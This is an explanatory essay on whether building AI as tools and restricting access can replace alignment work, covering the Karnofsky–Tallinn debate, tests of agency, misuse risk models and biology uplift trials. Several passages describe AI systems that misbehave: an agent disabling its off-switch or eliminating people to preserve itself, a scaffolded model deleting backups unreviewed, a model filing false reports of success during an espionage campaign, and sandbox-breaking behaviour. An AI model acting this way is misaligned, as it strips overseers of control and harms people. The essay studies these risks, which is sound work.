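# Can restricting access to tool AI substitute for solving alignment?

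## What is the claim, and how does a tool differ from an agent?

A tool AI gives information or plans to a person, who decides whether to act on them, and it has no goals of its own. An agent is an AI that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions, with little or no human approval of each step. People who study the risks of advanced AI have argued since at least 2011 about how much safer tools are than agents. Some hold that a powerful AI is dangerous only if people use it to do harm, so it should be built as a tool and kept away from those who would. Others answer that anyone operating a system more capable than people needs it to do what they intend, and that nobody yet knows how to guarantee this. They call an AI aligned if it tries to do what the people it is meant to serve want, and "solving alignment" means being able to secure this reliably in systems more capable than people.

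The substitution claim is the optimistic position that building AI as tools and restricting access to them makes it unnecessary to solve alignment. Access restriction means any measure that limits who can run, modify or copy an AI system, or which of its abilities they can use. Examples include a list of vetted customers and a guarded server room.

### Where the claim comes from

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute", a long critique of the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute worked on how to give a powerful AI goals that people could safely live with. It called this Friendliness, and its Friendliness theory is an ancestor of alignment research. Karnofsky's second objection, which the forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces,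 was that the institute had overlooked the difference between tools and agents. According to the entry on tool AI at LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the debate, he coined the term in that critique. He agreed that agents were dangerous but thought they were unnecessary, because a sufficiently intelligent tool would be extraordinarily useful and could even help to work out how to make an agent safe.

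Some people had told Karnofsky that somebody would build an agent anyway, to gain power and outrun rival teams. Under the heading "Race for power", he replied that even if this were true, it would not be an argument for Friendliness theory. He argued that it is already conventional wisdom that nobody should let a computer act in the world before being very sure it will help rather than harm. A programmer who launches a powerful agent to gain power is ignoring that wisdom out of greed, and would ignore Friendliness theory too, since applying it would slow the project down just as ordinary testing would. He concluded that the world needs security measures against such people, "aiming to stop humans from launching unsafe agent-AIs".

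The argument is that careful developers can make do with tools and reckless developers won't use alignment theory, so the theory helps in neither case. The second claim is weaker. Someone who wants an agent to bring him power has a selfish reason to care whether it does what he intends. Whether he would accept a delay to align it depends on how long the delay is, and alignment methods that take less work would shorten it.

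Karnofsky's 2012 security measures target people who launch agents, but the idea that the tool itself needs guarding is a year older. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed it over six weeks of emails, which follow the edited transcript of a call in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, was defending the institute. Karnofsky asked him to imagine a general AI that works like Google Maps. He wrote that it would be dangerous if its user were greedy or malicious, but he thought it would be safe if the user had good intentions, in particular a willingness to let other people keep him in check. He thought such a system could design superweapons for its owner, and that the first reckless and unethical person to switch one on would probably win control of the world.

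In a 2023 online discussion, one participant expected advanced AI to have alien goals and to act on them, but thought this a poor point to argue over, because many people doubt it and the case for danger doesn't depend on it. If intelligence does confer great power over the physical world, AI is dangerous whether or not it "wants" to kill anyone, just as a nuclear weapon is, because enough people want to destroy. Cults with thousands of members have tried to build nuclear weapons and to attack cities with biological ones. The participant meant this to widen the concern about AI, but another participant saw that it also gives optimists a possible remedy. If rogue humans were the whole danger, people would say that society already restricts many dangerous things to vetted staff and can do the same with AI. That remedy fails if the AI is an agent, because nobody can forbid an AI from using itself.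 Another reply argued that keeping tool AI from bad actors is not enough, and that alignment needs solving regardless of who controls the system.

People still disagree mainly about agency. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a blog post on Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that a crafty AI bent on destroying humanity could succeed, but questions whether anyone should reason about AI as though it had agency and preferences. *AGI isn’t just a technology* takes the opposite side but also locates the disagreement there. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) It argues that technologies do what their makers design them to do, apart from accidents and side effects, and that sceptics who call AI a technology are assuming that AI will too.

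### Four premises

For the substitution claim to hold, four things have to be true together:

1. The only danger from a tool is its user's intent.
2. Restrictions can keep dangerous people out for as long as the danger lasts.
3. The people who keep access will not misuse it.
4. Nobody turns the tools into agents, or builds agents instead.

Whether a failure of restriction shows that alignment is needed depends on which of the four premises is false. If restrictions leak, or if a trusted insider turns bad, somebody who intends harm has a powerful tool. The strategy has then failed to keep people safe, but this alone does not show that alignment research would have prevented the failure, because an AI that does exactly what its holder wants is no protection against a holder who wants a massacre. (It could be, if its alignment target, the person or group whose wishes it serves, were somebody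 other than the holder.) If tools can do harm that no user intended, or if somebody builds agents, then alignment is needed. So a critic can show that restriction is not enough by attacking any of the four premises, but has to rely mainly on the first or the last to show that alignment is indispensable. Debaters often fail to separate these two criticisms.

In 2011 Tallinn objected to the number of conditions. He took Karnofsky to be more than 99 per cent confident that the first AGI would be of the Google Maps kind, would have no side effects, and would not be used to create another kind of AGI. Tallinn gave this combination a probability of less than 10 per cent "based on the 'too many ANDs' heuristic alone", and probably less than 1 per cent after other evidence. Karnofsky replied that the restatement was not exactly his position but captured his main intuitions. The heuristic has force,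 because four independent premises that are each 80 per cent likely have only a 41 per cent chance of all being true. But the four premises above are not independent. A world that can keep thieves away from a powerful AI for decades can probably also supervise its own insiders, and may be able to stop people from building agents.

Practically all software in 2011 worked as a tool, so Karnofsky also treated tools as the default and put the burden on others to explain why AGI should differ. The case for that default has since weakened. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe the leading AI companies as increasingly focused on general-purpose agents.

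### Misuse, misalignment and extinction

Misuse means using an AI to cause harm on purpose. A chemist who gets a nerve gas recipe from a model and uses it is misusing the model, and the model may be perfectly aligned with the chemist. Misalignment means that a system pursues something other than what its developers or operators intend. An agent told to keep a website running would be misaligned if it disabled the switch that staff could use to turn the agent off, even if nobody involved wanted to cause harm.

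Bengio and colleagues describe two ways misalignment can arise. In goal misspecification, people state a goal that can be read in a way they did not intend, and the AI pursues that reading. In goal misgeneralisation, the AI learns a different goal from the one stated, even if the stated goal is flawless. The learned goal happens to produce the right behaviour throughout training and testing, but stops doing so after release.

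Some harms fit neither word. For example, a user may in good faith follow a bad plan from a tool. Karnofsky conceded that a tool could misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but he denied that it would have any reason to hide the mistake. Premise 1 therefore implicitly assumes that users will catch such errors before they become disasters.

Extinction means the death of every human being, as distinct from lesser catastrophes, including those that kill most people and those in which humanity survives but permanently loses control of its future. Bengio and colleagues separate the likelihood of an event from its severity, and rate loss of control as extremely severe because it could lead to extinction. An AI with a strong drive to preserve itself might, in the extreme case, eliminate the people who could switch it off. The substitution claim is about extinction, so a restriction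 could meet that standard and still fail to stop a pathogen that kills a billion people. In another respect the standard is harder to meet, because no one would be left to tighten the rules after a lapse that caused extinction, as survivors of a lesser disaster could. "For as long as the danger lasts", in premise 2, therefore has to mean without a single lapse that leads to extinction.

### Calculate and report, calculate and execute

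Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. It scores many possible routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. It doesn't drive the car, and a driver who dislikes the route can change a setting to get another.

He generalised this into two sets of instructions with the same first step. Both programs calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed body of data. A tool then summarises the calculation for its user: the winning action, what it would probably lead to, and which other actions scored well. An agent carries the winning action out. In the emails of 2011 Karnofsky had sketched the program in a few lines of code, which amount to

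$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; U\big(f(a, D)\big)$$

$\mathcal{A}$ is a fixed list of possible actions, and $D$ is the fixed data. The function $f$ predicts what would happen if action $a$ were taken, and $U$ scores that outcome by what the user has asked for. The tool only prints $a^{*}$, while the agent carries it out.

Both the tool and the agent optimise, but the tool searches a list for the best entry and then stops. Karnofsky argued that no line of the tool version instructs the program to bring anything about in the world. He considered it a category error to describe such a program as "wanting" something, and saw no reason to expect its report to be deceptive. Tallinn was still worried about the prediction function, $f$, because it would need to contain nearly all of the system's intelligence to be good enough for the job, and the sketch does not show how it works. Yudkowsky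 also argued, in a later reply to Karnofsky, that tools and agents raise similar difficulties of specification and safety.

The fixed data also matter, because a program that decides for itself to gather information is already acting. Karnofsky's tool instead reports that more data would help and explains how it would collect them. But he allowed exceptions. The tool could take a predetermined set of safe actions, such as querying a Google service, and could later skip human review for kinds of request that had proved harmless. Each exception moves a decision from the person to the program. A system with enough of them is an agent by any ordinary definition, even if nobody deliberately replaced "report" with "execute".

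A tool can also become an agent abruptly. Karnofsky argued that wherever programmers can separate a program's calculation from what follows it, they can have the program report the result instead of acting on it. The same separation lets someone else add the step that acts. Tallinn imagined somebody connecting the predictor to a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries it for which packets of data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that such an extension would probably, though not definitely, be rather trivial to add. He was still confident because he thought no reasonable person would be tempted to connect a tool to something that acts on its output.

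An oracle, in this literature, is an AI confined to answering questions, and it may have goals. Karnofsky complained that writers on oracles pictured either an agent in a box, whose keepers must stop it from getting out, or an AI carefully designed to want to answer helpfully. A tool in his sense has no desire to escape or to help, so it needs no box. An oracle and a tool might look identical to the user and differ only in their internal workings. Premise 1 is about tools in this strict sense, so evidence that a system only answers questions is not enough to show that it is a tool.

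### Three components of agency

Karnofsky's pair of programs makes agency look like a switch. Bengio and colleagues break it into three components, each a matter of degree.

Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Affordances are the actions available to a system, which give it the capacity to change the world. A person with locked-in syndrome may be highly intelligent but have no affordances. Goal-directedness means having preferences about outcomes. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier that only learns how probable each label is has no such preference, but on this account it acquires one if a label is given double weight in training.

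They hold that a system needs all three to pose the dangers of lost control, and that removing any one would deal with most of those dangers. Misuse would remain possible, because the non-agentic system they propose, Scientist AI, keeps the intelligence that a malicious user wants. They list the design of bioweapons among its possible abuses and call for security measures and laws to prevent such abuses. Their analysis thus supports part of premise 1, that a true tool is unlikely to escape human control, but it doesn't support premises 2 and 3, which the argument still needs.

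Replacing "execute" with "report" takes away a system's affordances, but it doesn't settle whether the system has goals. That depends on how the calculation works. If people wrote the program line by line, one can find out by reading the code. A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers that training has adjusted, and these are not sorted into a calculating part and an executing part, so one has to look for goals some other way.

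### Testing for agency

One way to tell a tool from an agent is to change the system's environment and see how it responds. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe stops the water very well, but it isn't an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

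Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability $q = 0.9$ and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ and otherwise slips to the opposite one. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.30. Now suppose the experimenter changes $q$ to 0.1 and the mouse learns this over repeated trials. The two probabilities swap, and a mouse that is after the cheese starts to choose left. It should also choose left if $q$ stays at 0.9 but the ice gets so bad that $p$ falls to 0.25. Going right is the better choice exactly when $(2p-1)(2q-1)$ is positive, and a mouse whose choices follow the sign of that product is an agent with respect to cheese. A clockwork mouse that always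 turns right is not an agent in this sense, although it behaves the same way at the original settings.

The same test applies to Google Maps. If someone enters a motorway closure in the data, the program displays another route, so it does adapt to that extent. But if drivers started doing the opposite of whatever the screen showed, a system trying to get them home quickly would begin to display the wrong route. Google Maps, as Karnofsky describes it, would still display the best-scoring route, because its calculation does not include the display's effect on the driver. A tool without goals can therefore be defined fairly precisely as a system whose reports do not depend on what they will get people to do. Premise 1 requires something like this to be true of systems far more capable than a route planner.

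Kenton and colleagues distinguish a system from the process that created it. If a heater began to cool the room instead of warming it, the thermostat controlling it would not adapt, so by their definition the thermostat is not an agent. Its designers would have built a different thermostat had they known, so the thermostat and the process that created it do count as an agent when taken together. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward): the training process is an agent, but the finished policy, once frozen, generally is not.

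A yes-or-no test fits poorly with a property that comes in degrees. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, therefore ask how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. For a goal $U$ and a pattern of behaviour $\pi$ their measure is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{D} \Big(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \tfrac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\Big)\Big]$$

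The sum runs over the system's decisions $D$, where $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information available at each decision and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. For each level of success at $U$ that the system could reach, the candidate $\pi'$ is the most random behaviour that reaches that level. Together, the candidates represent systems that pursue $U$ with every degree of competence, with nothing else assumed about them.

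Suppose a mouse sees cheese on one side or the other and heads towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best candidate does the same, and predicts the mouse's moves with an average log-probability of 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese. A mouse that always heads towards the cheese scores 0.69. One that moves at random scores 0, as does any system with respect to something it cannot affect.

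That last result is less reassuring about tools than one might hope. Tools do not act, but when a driver follows Google Maps, its directions affect the time of arrival. Judged by its outputs alone, it may well look goal-directed towards short journeys. Karnofsky had anticipated this point. He wrote that one can fit a utility function to any set of actions, but denied that a single such parameter drives the program. His definition concerns the program's internal workings, whereas this measure concerns behaviour and its effects. When nobody can interpret those workings, behaviour is much of the available evidence, and whether it reveals anything depends on the choice of experiments, such as whether the drivers follow the directions or defy them.

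### One model, two deployments

Suppose that a system administrator wants to free 50 gigabytes on a full server and turns to a language model.

The developers first trained the model to predict text. Bengio and colleagues say that at this stage it is not goal-directed and would continue from the administrator's question as people on the internet might have, perhaps with an answer and perhaps with another question. The developers then tuned it, typically with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training shifts it towards answers that rate well. This gives it some goal-directedness. The tuned model replies with a list of commands. The administrator notices that the third would delete last month's backups, strikes it out and runs the rest. So far the model has served as a tool, or at least as something that looks like one from the outside.

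The next day the administrator puts the same model in a scaffold, ordinary software that feeds a model's outputs back to it and lets it use other programs, so that it can act over many steps. The scaffold sends the model the instruction "free 50 gigabytes", runs the command it returns, appends the result to the text, and prompts it for the next command, repeating this until the disk has enough room. The model may well produce the same third line as before, but now the scaffold runs it and deletes the backups before anyone has read the command.

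Not one number inside the model has changed overnight.

| Property | Where it comes from | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and reasoning ability | Training, which stores it in the weights | Anyone who can retrain the weights |
| Leaning towards answers that people rate highly | Tuning, which also stores it in the weights | Anyone who can retrain the weights |
| The standing goal, "free 50 gigabytes" | Deployment: text that the scaffold sends | Whoever writes the instruction |
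| Memory of earlier steps | Deployment: text that the scaffold feeds back | Whoever writes the scaffold |
| Power to run commands | Deployment: permissions on the server | Whoever runs the server |
| A person's approval of each step | Deployment | Whoever runs the server |

The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them can run and retrain it. In this example, the weights supply the intelligence and the deployment supplies the affordances. Tuning puts some goal-directedness into the weights, and a scaffold can add more by stating a goal at every step. Bengio and colleagues note that this works even with an untuned model, because it will write what a person with that goal would plausibly have written. The maximum possible goal-directedness also rises with the number of steps. On the scale of MacDermott and colleagues, it is 0.69 for a single choice between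 two options and 69 for a hundred such choices.

Kenton and colleagues' verdict on frozen policies does not clearly apply to this case. If a capable model is told that the delete command on this server only moves files to another folder on the same disk, it will choose a different command. Its weights are frozen, but it has adapted to a change in what its actions do because the text described that change. Whether this counts as adapting "its policy" depends on whether the policy is the whole fixed mapping from text to text or the rule the model follows within one task. The second reading seems more useful for judging whether the backups are safe.

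Tuning also bears on the experiment with the contrary drivers. If the people who rate answers during tuning dislike warnings and mark down any answer that contains one, tuning will produce a model that leaves warnings out. The training process has then responded to how answers affect their readers, which Karnofsky's route planner never does. The finished model keeps this tendency in every deployment, including those where it only answers questions.

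Whether an AI is a tool therefore depends only partly on the model. Someone who has the weights can change everything listed in the table that does not depend on another person's server. A customer who uses the model through a provider's interface cannot retrain it at will, but can still write a loop that sends it questions and runs its answers, unless the provider notices and stops it. With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, no provider is in a position to notice.

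## What could a malicious person do with a powerful tool AI?

How dangerous a tool AI is in malicious hands depends on which weapons are possible, how hard they are to make and how many people want to use them. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked these questions about technology in general.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

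Nuclear fission was a grey ball, because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. In this history, the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, sees the danger but can't persuade his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why. If the US government believed him and closed the physics departments, the idle students would work out the secret, and scientists abroad would discover it independently. Confiscating glass would also fail, because glass is everywhere. In Bostrom's optimistic version, attackers destroy many cities, and the survivors live with informants, police raids on their homes and execution on the spot for owning the wrong materials. In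 the pessimistic version, society collapses until nobody can build a bomb.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point produce capabilities "that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, and the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely, and the "apocalyptic residual" are the few who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

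The argument depends heavily on that residual. Bostrom thinks any randomly selected person has some small chance of wanting to cause mass destruction, out of hatred, revenge, delusion, greed or curiosity, so if enough people are able to do it, somebody will. He points out that Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

A weapon could be harder to make than the one in the story and still destroy civilisation. Bostrom considers a project that takes five semi-skilled people a year. If it produces one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive. If it produces a biological agent that can kill billions after a single release, civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because only one group has to succeed. He regards the possibility of such a weapon as an open question and says only that it would be unreasonable to confidently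 rule it out.

A tool AI could find a black ball, or do the difficult part of making a known weapon for people who lack the skill. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* adds that large projects have always needed many people's labour. This has held back projects that most people would refuse to join or would try to stop, such as a plot to kill millions. If AI does the labour, the plotters need very few accomplices. A tool would remove only part of this protection, because it would replace the accomplices who think and plan but not those who do the physical work. AI Impacts concedes that the argument does not establish how large the effect is.

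### A model with invented numbers

Suppose that $N$ people have access to a tool that could help them cause a catastrophe, and that each has a chance $r$ of causing one in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that none of them does so is $(1-r)^N$. The yearly risk is therefore

$$P = 1-(1-r)^N$$

Nobody has measured $r$, so the numbers here are invented to illustrate the formula. If $r$ is one in ten million, the risk with a million users is about 9.5 per cent a year, or 63 per cent over a decade. With a thousand users, it is about 0.01 per cent a year, or 0.1 per cent over a decade. On these numbers, restricting access would greatly reduce the risk.

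Now let $m$ be the yearly chance that the AI causes a catastrophe unprompted. The total risk becomes

$$P = 1-(1-m)(1-r)^N$$

| People with access | Yearly risk if m is zero | Yearly risk if m is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 63% | 65% |
| 1 million | 9.5% | 14% |
| 100,000 | 1.0% | 5.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 5.0% |

The same cut from a million users to a thousand now lowers the total from about 14 per cent to about 5, and further cuts can't lower it any more. Over a decade, the cut reduces the risk from 78 per cent to 40. Premise 1 of the substitution claim amounts to the claim that $m$ is zero for a tool. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports no public evidence that even an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself, but that is compatible with a wide range of values of $m$ for systems more powerful than today's.

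The model assumes that users act independently, but they don't. Bostrom expects the first attack with an easy weapon to give other people the idea, which would raise $r$ for everyone afterwards. A shared cause can instead lower the risk of at least one catastrophe. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the tool is good enough to help an attacker at all, and that $r$ is one in a million if it is. The average $r$ is still one in ten million, but the yearly risk from a million users is 6.3 per cent instead of 9.5, because the same expected number of catastrophes is now concentrated in the case where the tool is good enough.

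Giving everyone the same $r$ may also make restriction look more effective than it is, because who keeps access matters more than how many people do. If the whole danger comes from a hundred people among the million, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, the risk with a million users is still about 9.5 per cent. If a restriction then limits access to a thousand vetted users, but ten of the hundred get around it, the risk is 1 per cent, which is a hundred times what the table gives for a thousand users.

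Finally, $m$ probably depends on $N$. More users mean more copies of the AI running in more places, some in scaffolds that let it act, so restricting access may lower $m$ as well. But restriction could raise $m$ if it excludes outside researchers who would have found a dangerous fault.

### How much does AI help a novice in biology?

An individual's $r$ is the chance that they try to cause a catastrophe multiplied by the chance that they succeed. AI mainly affects the chance of success, and most published measurements concern people with little training in biology.

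AI models can help novices a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems relevant to biosecurity, some of which took up to 13 hours. The novices worked with either AI models or only the internet (ten alternated between the two). Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting all the help available. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

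A researcher writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, recalls that OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, but that it was still unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work otherwise beyond them. He and others tested this in the summer of 2025.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial of 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, while 76 could use only the internet. For eight weeks, the participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory, without teachers or written protocols, on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus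 from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and generally got further through the steps of each. Pooling all the tasks after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

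This trial is the best evidence against the view that AI already turns beginners into virologists, but it is weak evidence that AI's help is negligible. The researchers had planned for 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. With so few finishers, the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Even a modest effect could matter if many people are trying. In the invented model, a tool that made every attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed would raise the yearly risk from a million people from 9.5 to 13 per cent. A tool that made every attempt 2.6 times as likely to succeed, the upper end of the interval, would raise it to 23 per cent. If the risk without AI is close to zero, though, it would stay very low even with the larger increase.

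### Skill and materials

The most common objection to all this is that biology depends on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people pick up at the bench and cannot easily write down. The trial seems to support that objection, but much of the failure came from bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' notebooks and conversations. In one task, 56 people in the AI group had apparently chosen the right ingredients and only 12 finished, which suggested that they lacked practical skill. But many had requested several ingredients and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked, so as many as 41 per cent of those with a workable plan succeeded. That figure covers one task out of five, and it is an upper estimate because those who planned badly might have been clumsy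 too. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes behind the bad advice.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, challenge the objection more directly. They argue that people use "tacit knowledge" to mean very different abilities. Basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without, whereas diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They think the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. The trial partly supports this argument. More than half of the internet group learned to keep cells alive, which the researchers had expected to be hard for beginners, but about 94 per cent of all participants failed to complete the core sequence in eight weeks. A determined person could spend longer and use a newer model.

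AI may also come to do more of the skilled work itself. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, found that AI agents could begin to operate biology software that normally requires an expert, though not reliably. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments on DNA. People built and stocked the laboratory and repaired its equipment, and Turner notes that the work does not establish that a novice could do anything dangerous there. In both cases, agents do work that a tool would leave to its user, so the findings bear on a world in which premise 4 has already failed.

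Obtaining materials is the more durable obstacle. Hong and colleagues gave their participants a stocked laboratory, but an attacker would have to obtain one without attracting attention, and advice doesn't supply it. However, guarding materials is also a restriction, and like a restriction on the AI, it has to hold for as long as the danger lasts. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the research organisation RAND counts ingredient screening as one of several layers of protection and warns that no single safeguard is enough.

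### Newer models and actual misuse

No one appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models, or one with experienced biologists, who might get further with the same help. Evidence on these two cases comes mostly from system cards, the documents in which developers report a model's abilities and safety tests.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. *CB Threat Models* defines a CB-1 model as one that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to obtain and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. In July 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. A month earlier, it had found the CB-2 decision harder for the more powerful Mythos 5, which it thought could significantly help well-resourced attackers if run without safeguards. Anthropic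 judged, with some uncertainty, that a smaller model, Sonnet 5, gives limited help to people who otherwise lack the ability.

The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from the card for Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. Teams spent up to 16 hours on stand-in scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. In the first, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the second. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model does not reach CB-2. The blogger agrees, but objects that nobody knows what score would have changed the decision. Anthropic was also judging its own product, and participants' impressions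 of how much a model helped are a poor substitute for a control group. In the 2025 trial, the AI group's belief that the models were helping fell between the second week and the eighth.

There is also some evidence on motive. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). The wording doesn't show what the scientists intended. If any of them meant harm, they already had the expert judgement that novices lack.

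Misuse in hacking is better documented. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people making a handful of decisions, and said that a small number of the break-ins succeeded. Claude's output also included false reports of success. ABC7 San Francisco's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) reports that elaborate cyberattacks no longer need sophisticated skills, and that even lone individuals can mount attacks that would have been impossible a year earlier. This is the reduced need for accomplices that AI Impacts describes. The espionage campaign is good evidence that people misuse AI, but because Claude acted as an agent that ran the attack step by step, the campaign is poor evidence of how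 much harm people could do with a tool that only answers questions.

### Do defenders keep up?

Defenders can use AI too. AI Impacts acknowledges, against its own argument, that if AI speeds up intellectual work in general, it should also speed up the work that protects people from dangerous technologies.

This is already happening in software. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model rediscovered 89.6 per cent of 1,829 known security flaws in Anthropic's own test. The model may have read about those flaws in training, so the experience of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is more convincing. Mozilla's engineers have used successive Claude models to find flaws in Firefox. One engineer says that each round has left fewer and subtler flaws, although Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled the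 previous version's discovery figures.

Defenders have an advantage in software that they lack in biology. Once Mozilla has repaired a flaw, it can send the repair to every user within days. A vaccine has to be designed, tested, manufactured and given to billions of people while the disease spreads. The British government has put £100 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab, partly to speed up work on vaccines and medicines, Hindustan Times reports. AI may well shorten the design stage, but it will do less to speed up the injections. Bostrom acknowledges that some weapons may have no affordable protection, which would leave the world permanently vulnerable.

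The objection also depends on who gets the tool first. Anthropic gives Mythos 5.2 to approved organisations and offers everyone else a version that blocks high-risk requests, which lets defenders find flaws before most attackers can look for them. So the stronger this objection is, the more it relies on access restrictions, even though it might seem to make them unnecessary.

### From catastrophe to extinction

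Bostrom counts civilisation as devastated if 15 per cent of the world's population dies, or if global GDP falls by more than half for over a decade. That death toll would be about 1.2 billion people, leaving some seven billion survivors. He defines a separate version of the hypothesis for extinction and the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, and deliberately uses this lower threshold in his main discussion. Since the substitution claim is about extinction, the argument from misuse also needs the premise that some of these catastrophes would kill everyone.

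Killing everyone would be much harder than killing many people. A disease would have to reach remote islands and isolated settlements and kill even people with unusual resistance to it, while survivors tried to hide. A cyberattack that shut down every power station would not directly kill people who live without electricity. Fewer people would also have a motive to kill everyone. An extortionist needs somebody left alive to pay, and a person who hates one nation or religion usually wants another to survive.

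Defenders of the misuse argument can reply that if millions of people have the tool, many may attack within the same few years, each hitting a society that is less able to respond. Designed diseases could also be worse than any natural disease on record. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute have used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that attack bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked, according to Hindustan Times, though such a virus is a long way from one that kills every human being. A tool far more capable than people might also find methods that nobody has thought of. These are reasons not to set the chance of extinction at zero, but they don't show how high it is.

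Suppose that one misuse catastrophe in a thousand kills everyone, which is another invented number. A million users then create a yearly extinction risk of about 0.01 per cent before anybody restricts access. A misaligned agent might be more thorough, because it could keep looking for survivors and change its methods when they adapted. If one in ten of the catastrophes that AI causes unprompted led to extinction, an $m$ of 5 per cent would add 0.5 per cent a year, fifty times as much as the million users. Cutting the number of users to a thousand would then prevent nearly all of the deliberate catastrophes but hardly change the total risk of extinction. An optimist who accepts premise 1 will answer that $m$ is zero for a tool, so all of the risk comes from the million users and restricting access removes almost all of it.

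## How is access to AI restricted, and how long do the restrictions hold?

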